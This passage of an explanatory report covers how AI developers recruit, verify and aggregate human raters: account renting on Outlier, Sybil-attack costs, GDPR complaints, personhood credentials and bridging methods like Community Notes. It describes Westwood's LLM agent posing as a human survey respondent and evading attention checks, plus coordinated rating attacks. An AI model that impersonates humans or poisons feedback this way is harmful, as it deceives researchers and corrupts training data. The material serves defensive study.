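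*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that two other judges were closer to experts than to crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance, but not on fluency. In the emotional support studies by Chi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, the judges also agreed with trained raters more than ordinary raters did. All of these judges scored named qualities, while MultiPref asked which answer was better overall. That may explain why the results differ in direction, but a proper test would ask the same raters both kinds of question about the same items. A developer that wants an AI judge to stand in for a particular pool of raters needs to check it against that pool.

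### The market for professional raters

AI companies increasingly want professionals, which 凤凰网 traces to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for work. A computer can test whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor, which supplies many of these people, began in 2023 as a service that matched technology companies with engineers abroad.

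Some advertised rates are high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an offer of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more. Average earnings look more modest. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, or about three hours' work at the $45 rate that attracted Katya, the content marketer described earlier.

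Recruiters look for a relevant career, but the work also has to suit the applicant. Mercor's AI interviewer asked an applicant named Katya specific questions about her CV. According to bianet, the people who do this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people adding a second job to a full-time one, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A lawyer with a full caseload is probably less likely to apply than one between jobs, so even a pool of only lawyers may not represent the profession.

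Raters can also be given work outside the expertise they were hired for. Katya's second project was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She had to judge whether the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A career in marketing may help a rater judge the first, but it is weak evidence that she knows what tone a learner in Hanoi would welcome.

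There is little direct evidence on how hiring professionals changes the values a model expresses, but requiring raters to have a degree could change which answers they favour. Suppose 30 percent of adults have a degree, and 60 percent of graduates but only 40 percent of other adults prefer an answer full of caveats. That answer would lose a majority vote among all adults, with 46 percent support, but win among graduates. Professional habits could add to the effect if, for example, doctors and lawyers favour referrals more than their patients and clients do.

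Criteria written by professionals could spread those habits further than individual ratings, since developers can apply one criterion to thousands of answers. Civil rights attorneys might require any answer about police stops to advise saying nothing until a lawyer arrives. They know the legal risk of talking, but someone who mainly wants to get home may weigh that risk differently. The developer could have attorneys decide which legal claims are correct and which risks an answer must mention, and ask a sample of the public how firmly the answer should tell people what to do.

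## Verifying that raters are real and separate people

Paying attorneys to judge legal claims helps only if the attorneys do the judging themselves. Someone else may be using an attorney's account, or the attorney may be pasting the questions into a chatbot. Platforms check identities to prevent four kinds of failure, and a check that catches one often misses the others.

| Failure | Checks that can catch it | How it can still get through |
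|---|---|---|
| One person holds many accounts | Allowing one account per identity document or per face | Other people lend or sell their documents |
| A rater gives a false location or credential | Address, tax and network checks; asking the body that issued a licence | The rater works from the account of someone who meets the rule |
| A rater hands the work to an AI | Screen monitoring; records of typing and pasting; detectors of AI writing | The rater reads the AI's answer off a second device |
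| Software runs the whole account | Live face checks at sign-up and at intervals; records of behaviour over time | A real person passes the face check and then starts the software |

### Borrowed accounts and borrowed answers

A document check shows that an identity card is genuine and, with a selfie, that its owner was present, but not who does the work afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. Outlier's pay varies by country, so people in low-wage countries have a reason to work from accounts registered elsewhere.

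A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, a service that made the internet traffic appear to come from a private home in Spain. Outlier sent a code to the reporter's Spanish phone and asked for photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. Other account holders rent out their accounts. One Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of his account let him keep half the earnings. A man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

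People in an illicit market made these claims to strangers, so the claims show that the trade exists but not how large it is. Some sellers are also swindlers. One asked $70 for an account, took $100 and delivered nothing. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it didn't say whether it can be certain who performs the tasks.

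A borrowed account matters more for some rating tasks than for others. One worker AlgorithmWatch interviewed, a mathematical problem-solver in Nairobi, had used an Italian account. His location hardly affects whether he can spot a mistake in a proof. But if a developer wants to know what Italians find offensive, his ratings are wrongly counted as Italian, and the quota for Italy looks full when it isn't.

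Raters who hand their work to an AI cause a different problem, because several may use the same AI. As in the earlier jury calculation, a majority of five is more accurate than a single rater only if the five work independently. If all five copy the same chatbot, their majority is right only as often as the chatbot is, and their unanimous votes look like strong agreement. All five could be real people with valid passports and one account each, so checking identities and accounts wouldn't reveal the problem.

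### What it costs to reverse a vote

In a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many separate participants to gain influence. Suppose 550 honest voters prefer answer A and 450 prefer answer B. An attacker who adds 101 false accounts, all voting for B, makes B win 551 to 550.

An attacker can influence training without changing which answer wins. If honest raters cast 550 votes for answer A and 450 for answer B, the best-fitting gap between the answers' reward scores is ln(550/450), or 0.20 in A's favour. Fifty false accounts voting for B reduce the gap to ln(550/500), or 0.10.

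Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the cost of each account. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, an AI-generated survey response cost about five cents, while people typically earned $1.50 for completing the survey. The table compares that five-cent cost with the cost when each false account also needs a verified identity, using the $70 asking price from the Outlier trade as an example.

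| Honest votes | False accounts needed | Cost at $0.05 per response | Cost if each identity adds $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 to 495 | 11 | $0.55 | $771 |
| 550 to 450 | 101 | $5.05 | $7,075 |
| 700 to 300 | 401 | $20.05 | $28,090 |

If the platform pays $1.50 per response and doesn't check identities, the attacker profits by $1.45 per account, or about $146 for reversing the 550-to-450 vote. If each account needs a $70 identity, it has to complete 49 paid surveys before it makes a profit. A platform that usually finds false accounts sooner than that removes the financial motive. Someone who cares about the result itself will still pay if the reversal is worth more than $7,075 to them, and they can reuse the accounts in the next vote.

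Checks that block some false accounts raise the price of an attack further. If the checks stop 90 percent of false accounts before they vote, the attacker needs to buy about 1,010 to get 101 through, which would cost roughly $70,700. Identity checks still protect one-sided results much better than close ones. 404 Media reports that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in the seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

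Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes are exposed to the same kind of manipulation. A higher rank has commercial value, neighbouring models often have similar scores, and a site that lets anyone vote without an account makes it easy for one person to pose as many. Requiring identity documents would make this harder, but it would also drive away many of the volunteers the site depends on.

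### What an AI respondent can do

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether software could complete surveys without being noticed. Westwood built an agent in which a language model decided what to answer and another part read the survey page and entered the answers. Each run began with an invented person, with details such as age, income, education and home state, and the agent kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. It paused for a realistic reading time, moved the mouse like a person, and made and corrected typing mistakes.

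The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question required humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi. The main model, OpenAI's o4-mini, typed 17 every time, as did seven of nine other models by default. When naming the capitals of the US states, the agent got 95.5 percent right while playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30 percent right while playing someone who hadn't finished high school. Looking for suspiciously perfect scores on a knowledge test therefore isn't enough to expose such an agent.

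The agent made some mistakes that a researcher might notice. Its overall score of 74.8 percent on the capitals was implausibly high for ordinary respondents, and it never agreed with two statements on a scale that measures a desire for chaos. But Westwood used a single prompt of about 500 words and didn't tune it to most of the tests. Someone trying to deceive a particular platform could keep adjusting the prompt.

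These results come from surveys, but they also apply to qualification tests for raters. Questions like the "age 500" one described earlier can still catch a person who is rushing, but a capable language model will pass them and will probably do well on a test of written instructions too.

### How common AI respondents are

A study from April 2026 looked for AI respondents in actual surveys and found few. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not written by a human. They flagged around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk therefore supplied about 8 percent of all responses but more than half of the flagged ones. An average across all 13 suppliers would hide how much the choice of supplier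 matters.

This is compatible with Westwood's result, because Westwood measured what an agent can do once it has a survey, while the April study estimated how often agents take part. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three situations: a person who uses AI to help with answers, a person who gives an agent a link to a survey, and an agent that belongs to a survey panel with no human involved. The last, which Westwood didn't test, is much harder because the agent has to acquire an identity, build up a history and get past the panel's checks for unusual patterns across many surveys. But a person with a genuine account can let an agent do the surveys, and the agent then has that person's identity and history.

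The flagged responses also don't look like they came from Westwood's agent. Their consistency and comprehension were poor, whereas three chatbots that the April researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead researcher, thinks most of the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

There are reasons to be cautious about the low figure. Prolific funded the study and benefits from evidence that its participants are genuine. Gordon and another researcher on the study work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The study also relied on Prolific's own detector, which outside researchers can't examine. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that this makes the findings impossible to verify. Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, make a similar complaint about Westwood,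 who has withheld the agent's code. Westwood has a good reason not to publish a working tool for fraud, but outsiders can't test either the agent or the detector.

In its own trial, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent. That rate would produce about 115 false alarms in 4,800 responses, more than the researchers flagged, so humans may have written all the flagged responses from the first 12 suppliers. But a rate of 2.4 percent can't explain the 16 percent flagged on Mechanical Turk.

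Missed agents are a bigger concern. In the trial, five systems completed the survey 25 times each, but none was an agent built by an outsider to evade this detector. If the detector caught only one in five such agents, a flagged rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of 5 percent. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the results may not apply to new accounts.

Partial use of AI is probably much more common than fully automated accounts. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 percent of a Prolific sample said they used AI to answer open-ended questions, although this could include people who do so only occasionally. Evidence from written answers is also of limited use for preference data, because a rater who clicks on A or B produces no text to analyse, and one who asks a chatbot which to click may leave little trace. The April figure may not describe the end of 2026,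 since agents have improved quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't be confident of predicting the situation even a couple of months ahead.

### Who loses when checks get stricter

Stricter identity checks can distort a result just as the false accounts they remove can. Suppose a new rule in the vote of 550 to 450 requires a passport and a smartphone with a good camera. If 20 percent of A's supporters but only 2 percent of B's can't or won't comply, B wins 441 to 440 with no false accounts. These percentages are invented, but people without documents, recent migrants and people who distrust technology companies may well have unusual views on some of the questions raters answer.

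Identification may also change what people are willing to say. A rater might judge conversations about abortion, illegal drugs or their own government, and honest ratings could reveal a good deal about the rater. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for its freelancers allows the company to give customers a worker's name, location and work history to match workers with projects or to show that it has confirmed their identity. The company may also share what the worker wrote on a customer's tasks. A developer can reduce this risk by having one organisation verify raters and pass on only a random number with each rating, so that the people who read the ratings don't know who gave them.

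Face checks add a further risk, because workers can't replace their face data if it leaks, as they could a password. Scale AI's policy allows the company and its contractors, such as the verification firm Persona, to collect selfies, facial measurements and images of identity documents at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". The company may keep the measurements for up to two years after the worker last uses its services, or for as long as the law requires. Workers can choose another way to verify themselves only "under certain circumstances".

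### The complaints over Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers to undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers.

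Each complaint concerns an individual worker, and Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, divides their content into three grievances:

- Advertising and analytics tools tracked people while they worked and passed details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- Workers had to go through repeated identity checks with Persona. The complaints describe the repetition as unexplained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.
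- Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer.

The complaints draw on research by DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software for workers. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) ("Exploited and surveilled"), an article from the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, reports that the researchers interviewed 35 people and identified 16 tracking tools. Reuters, which saw the complaints, reports up to 19 tools.

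Scale rejected the allegations as "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. The company said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when these reports appeared.

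The trade in rented accounts gives Scale a plausible reason to repeat the face checks. An owner who passes one check and hands over the password has to come back for the next, which makes renting less convenient. This doesn't justify the advertising trackers, because sending data to social networks, as noyb alleges they did, probably didn't help Scale verify who was doing the work.

Consent is likely to be a central issue. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using facial measurements to identify people without explicit consent or another exception, and a company's own legitimate interest isn't one. Yet Scale's 2025 policy gives its "legitimate interest" in reducing fraud as the legal basis for identity checks. Scale may obtain explicit consent separately, during the check, but regulators would then have to decide whether workers give it freely when they could lose their income by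 refusing.

Checks for AI use raise a similar question. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines Outlier's August 2026 notice on screen monitoring. On monitored projects, Scale can capture an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications. It normally deletes the images after seven days but keeps video for up to 90 days. Workers who refuse can stay on the platform but can't do paid work on those projects. In severe cases, a worker can be suspended or lose pay over a single image, so a false alarm can be expensive. For this monitoring, Scale openly relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent.

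### Proving uniqueness without a name

To stop Sybil attacks, a platform needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person, not who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove this without revealing who anyone is. A trusted organisation, such as a government office, checks each person once and issues them one digital credential, which contains a secret number and can stay on their phone.

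When the person joins a rating platform, the phone uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It can also send a code calculated from the secret number and the platform's name:

`code = f(secret number, platform name)`

The function f always gives the same code for the same inputs, so someone who tries to open a second account on the same platform produces the same code, and the platform refuses it. The code is different on another platform, so the two companies can't use it to link the accounts. Nobody can work out the secret number from the code, and the organisation that issued the credential can't trace where the person uses it.

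In the vote of 550 to 450, an attacker would now need credentials from 101 people. If the platform accepts three issuers and each gives everyone one credential, 34 people would be enough. Accepting more issuers therefore lets in people whom one issuer excludes, but it also lets each person open more accounts.

A personhood credential does little about the other failures. Its owner can lend it, use AI to choose the answers or leave an agent running, and real people can still agree on how to vote. It also doesn't prove that the owner is Italian or a pharmacist, unless the issuer adds a way to prove this separately. Paid raters lose some of the anonymity because someone has to send them money and may have to report it to the tax office. The method is better suited to volunteers and public votes, since nobody needs their names for payment.

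The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It launched in 2023, before Adler and colleagues published their proposal. A device scans a person's irises to check that they haven't registered before, and the person can then prove to other services that they are unique without giving a name. The scans have caused disputes, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting them in Spain.

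Governments are also introducing digital identity wallets. A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026 and to let people use pseudonyms where a service has no legal need for their name. Someone could still create several pseudonyms, so a rating platform would need to limit each person to one.

EU law may come to favour checks that leave biometric data with its owner. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* quotes a proposed GDPR exception for confirming someone's identity when the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under that person's sole control. Comparing a face with a template stored only on the person's own phone might qualify, but sending a selfie to a company for storage probably wouldn't.

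## Combining ratings from groups that disagree

Once a developer has admitted raters who are real, separate people, it still has to combine their conflicting ratings into one result. Under majority voting, the largest group that agrees decides the result. If 60 percent of the pool answers one way on a hundred questions and 40 percent answers the other way, the larger group decides all hundred. An eligibility rule that changes those shares to 45 and 55 percent would reverse every result.

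Bridging combines ratings so that an item scores well only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes its goal as greater understanding and trust across divides. Software can't measure that directly. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which is about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that designers usually measure "diverse approval" instead, meaning approval from clusters of people who would normally disagree.

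### Polis and group-aware consensus

Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. They don't declare which group they belong to. As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain, the software estimates the votes people haven't cast, places everyone on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters. It then calculates each statement's group-aware consensus:

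`score = product over groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)`

Each term estimates the probability that a random member of that group agrees. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted and make it less extreme when few people have. Three agreements in three votes give an estimate of 0.80, while 300 in 300 give almost 1. The correction hardly matters in large groups, so the following examples leave it out.

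Suppose one group makes up 90 percent of participants and another makes up 10 percent.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 0.57 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has more support overall, but Y has the higher score. Only Y passes a cutoff of 0.723, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) arrived at in *Collective Constitutional AI* when choosing public statements for an Anthropic model's constitution.

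Suppose an eligibility rule excludes the small group. The software splits the remaining participants into two clusters, and in each, 95 percent agree with X and 86 percent agree with Y. X now scores 0.90 and passes, ahead of Y, which still scores 0.74. Someone reading the scores could not tell from them that a group is missing.

Admitting a few of the group's members may not help. If they are only 10 of 1,000 participants, the software could easily put them in a cluster with 490 other people. That cluster's agreement with X would be 94.3 percent, and X would still score 0.90. Bridging can protect a group only if the developer admits enough of its members for the software to detect it.

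The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 86 percent agreement in every group scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.64 with three. A statement with equal support in every group needs about 85 percent agreement to pass a cutoff of 0.723 if there are two groups, and about 90 percent if there are three.

Polis scores a statement by multiplying its approval rates in each group. Every group has equal weight whatever its size, so one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well. This protects minorities but can have odd results. Blair and colleagues consider groups of 70 and 30 percent and two statements that each have 60 percent approval overall. If both groups approve of the first statement at that rate, it scores 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves of the second but only 43 percent of the larger group does, it scores 0.43, so Polis ranks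 the second statement higher even though most of the larger group doesn't approve of it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which gives scores of 0.60 and 0.43 and reverses the order.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and rate one another's notes. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, explain that X avoids majority voting because it would encourage biased notes. X's software places every rater and note on a line and fits this formula to the ratings:

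`rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor`

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The global mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this rater is. The factors are the positions of the rater and the note on the line. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side, and it lowers the prediction when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept reflects how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint, after accounting for the other terms.

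The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, by finding values that predict the ratings closely while penalizing large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so when either could explain why people like a note, the model mostly attributes it to their viewpoint.

In the code that X released in June 2025, the basic rule was to publish a note if its intercept was above 0.4 and its factor was between -0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives essentially the same thresholds for the core model and adds further conditions. X also runs other models for particular topics, languages and newer regions.

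Suppose 90 percent of raters are at +1 on the line and 10 percent are at -1, and the global mean and rater intercept sum to 0.4 for everyone. Raters at +1 give note A an average rating of 1.0, and raters at -1 give it 0.1. Both groups give note B an average of 0.85. A has the higher overall average, 0.91 to 0.85. But if we ignore the penalty, the model gives A an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.45, because 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.0 and 0.4 + 0.15 - 0.45 = 0.1. It gives B an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0, so only B qualifies.

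If the raters at -1 had never joined, the model would have based its line on some other disagreement. The remaining raters all like A, so it could have received an intercept of 0.6 and qualified easily.

A shortage of raters is a practical problem in small languages. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million notes, of which only 1,921 were in Greek script. X published 7.8 percent of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, while the overall median was 37. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek publication rate to 11.7 percent, which suggests that the main problem was too few raters. The adjustment is imperfect because publication itself can attract ratings. Hindi notes remained below the overall rate even after the adjustment.

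### Disagreements that one line misses

Two people can share a political position but differ over whether to trust health agencies or official statistics. A single line, or axis, can't represent both kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether this matters by refitting the basic Community Notes model with more axes. A second axis reduced the error in predicting ratings the model hadn't seen by 6 percent, while a third axis reduced it by only 0.3 percent.

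They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. To check that a second axis reflects raters' views and not just the subject of a note, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on those subjects. The second axis improved these predictions more than the first did. This is good evidence that raters differ in a second way, but weaker evidence that the difference is trust in institutions, because the second axis in this test only loosely matched the original.

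Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that also divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. They also had low intercepts in the two-axis model, so adding an axis without changing the publication rule wouldn't have published them. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either, which would be more lenient.

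Polis has a similar weakness, since its scores depend on how the software draws the clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to draw them. Blair and colleagues propose averaging over many divisions instead. To score a statement, they use each of the other statements to split participants into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. They measure how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each split, then average the results.

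Suppose four of six people approve of statement P and two approve of statement Q. One of Q's two supporters also approves of P, as do three of the other four people. Polis multiplies these two approval rates, so P scores 1/2 × 3/4, or 0.375, on this split. With a hundred statements, P does well only if it has support on both sides of many of the resulting splits.

In tests on votes from French presidential elections and Polis, these measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own method. But the average still depends on what people vote on. If 90 statements are about taxes and 10 are about religion, a religious divide will have little effect on the score. No method of averaging can account for disagreement with people who aren't in the pool.

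### Bland results and divisive facts

Bridging may favour notes that nobody objects to. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 27 percent of notes about scams, but about 7 percent of those on immigration or elections and 6 percent of those on Israel and Gaza. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) worry that AI systems that write notes would settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style to get their notes published.

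Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make disagreement more constructive, not to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things. That is a fair description of the goal, but a score based on approval doesn't distinguish a reply that helps opponents understand each other from one that avoids the subject.

The objection is more serious for questions of fact. Stewart and colleagues cite a report on election misinformation in which 74 percent of accurate notes didn't get enough agreement for publication. A true note can go unpublished because one side dislikes it. Bridging therefore seems a poor way to decide whether a medical dose is safe, since a group's objection doesn't make the dose less safe. It also hides the spread of opinion from a developer who wants to know what a community thinks. It is better suited to disputes over how a model should behave, such as how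 to present the arguments about inheritance tax, where the developer wants a result that several groups can accept.

### Slow publication and the use of precedent

Bridging also needs enough ratings from both sides, which takes time. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, most misleading posts are past their peak. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which posts received about 50 percent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 percent fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours.

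Part of the delay comes from the penalty on intercepts, which pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte works out the effect for a note with k ratings:

`note intercept = average excess × k / (k + 8.97)`

The average excess is how far a note's ratings exceed, on average, what the model expects from those raters' generosity and viewpoints. In the earlier example, note B's excess was 0.45, so it would need 72 ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40. A note with an excess of 0.6 would need 18. Requiring more ratings protects X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ones, but many notes never get enough. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the core model's intercept test. About a third would pass with more ratings of the same kind.

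To shorten the wait, Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent. The rule summarises the evidence for a note in eight numbers, four for each side of the line:

- support from raters on that side
- opposition from them
- how many of them rated the note
- how many of those are far from the centre.

The rule publishes a note only if its evidence is at least as good on all eight numbers as that of at least five notes X has already published. The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have evidence at least as good as its own on every number. It must still meet all these conditions after one strong opposing rating is added.

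Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using the ratings they had received. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670, and 69,074 notes were in both sets. For those shared notes, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The average gain was larger, at 9.3 hours, because the rule avoided some very long delays.

To compare quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. The share of helpful ratings was 85.8 percent for notes that only the rule published, 86.5 percent for notes that only X published and 92.0 percent for notes that both published. The rule's additions were therefore about as good as the notes that only X published, but worse than X's published notes overall. About a third of the notes that the rule published early would no longer have qualified when X finalised their status.

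Adding the rule to X's system would make it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 5.6 percent of targeted notes instead of 24.4 percent, while five accounts could promote 17.7 percent instead of 4.0 percent. The tests ignored ratings from people who joined after the start, because the rule had no position for them on the line. A working version would need to update those positions regularly, or newcomers' ratings would never count. The rule would still rely on one line, and on precedents chosen mainly using that line, so it wouldn't solve the problem of divisions the line doesn't capture.

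### Coordinated raters

Requiring approval from several groups gives each a kind of veto, which a coordinated group can exploit. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters were attackers who marked down helpful notes that leaned towards one side and otherwise rated honestly.

When attackers made up about 20 percent of raters, they suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted and left other notes largely unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the notes they targeted. X's software discards raters who agree with its verdicts less than two thirds of the time, and it uses a record of agreement called Rating Impact to decide who may write notes. But enough attackers can change the verdicts, and the software then no longer identifies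 those attackers as unreliable.

The simulated attackers were very capable, since they recognised helpful notes and marked down a target whenever they could. Even without attackers, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes, so manipulation isn't the whole problem. X also has more than a million raters, so 5 percent of them would be over 50,000 accounts.

Attackers who concentrate on a few notes need far fewer accounts. *Gaming Consensus* used past data from X to show that fewer than ten ratings could push as many as 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold, and that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Its researchers have since added protections to X's algorithm. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a small network that supported Britain's Conservatives and voted down 97 percent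 of corrective notes on certain posts. Many of those notes lost their "helpful" status, although the network may not have been the only reason.

A developer with paid raters has an advantage over X because it can decide who rates each item. If 5 percent of the pool are attackers and each item goes to ten raters at random, the chance that at least half of the ten are attackers is about 1 in 16,000. If 20 percent of the pool are attackers, the chance is about 3 percent. Random assignment stops attackers from gathering on one item, but it helps less when they are a large part of the pool. Truong and colleagues' main simulations also assigned notes at random, and 20 percent was still enough.

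An attack may also be detectable. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that X's algorithm published fell from about 20 percent to about 1 percent. A developer could watch for such a drop but would need a reliable way to tell which side a note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

### Training a model on bridged ratings

A developer can also use bridging to train a model. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose reinforcement learning from community feedback. It resembles RLHF, but the reward is a note's predicted intercept instead of its predicted popularity among raters in general. A reward model predicts how different types of people would rate a note. The software calculates the note's intercept from these predictions and trains the writing model to produce notes with higher intercepts. People still rate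 the finished notes and decide which ones X publishes.

Training a model on this reward reproduces the problems of bridging. If raters approve of confident, well-written notes that contain errors, the model will learn to write them. To avoid blandness, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or approach, but someone has to decide how much to reward novelty. The reward model also can't reliably predict the ratings of a group that has supplied few or none.

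Early evidence suggests that AI can write notes that appeal across political divides. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI-written notes more favourably than human-written ones. The difference was largest among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning ones. This comparison doesn't show how much training on bridged ratings would add.

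*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment that used agreement between groups to label training data. The researchers simulated three types of user with different preferences for reply length. For each pair of replies, they sampled a choice from every type, repeated this until all three chose the same reply, and used that choice to train a small Llama model.

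Counting only unanimous choices can reverse the result that ordinary preference data gives. Suppose two groups choose answer A 75 percent of the time and a third chooses it only 5 percent of the time. If each label comes from a group picked at random, A wins 51.7 percent of the labels. The probability that all three groups choose A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.028, and the probability that all three choose B is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.059. A therefore wins only 32 percent of unanimous choices, because the third group's strong preference outweighs the weaker preferences of the other two.

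Labels like these would be expensive to collect from people. The three groups agree in only 8.75 percent of rounds, so each label takes about 11 rounds, or 34 individual choices. The developer would also need to know each rater's group and have admitted enough people from all three.

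## Using raters' track records to decide who stays

A rater who passes the entry rules can still lose influence or access later. Many programmes compute a reputation score from each rater's past ratings and use it to grant new rights, count some people's ratings more than others', or remove people from the pool.

### How a score is computed

Community Notes, the programme on X described earlier, publishes its method. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives this formula:

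`rater score = (matches - 10 × abuse errors) / valid ratings`

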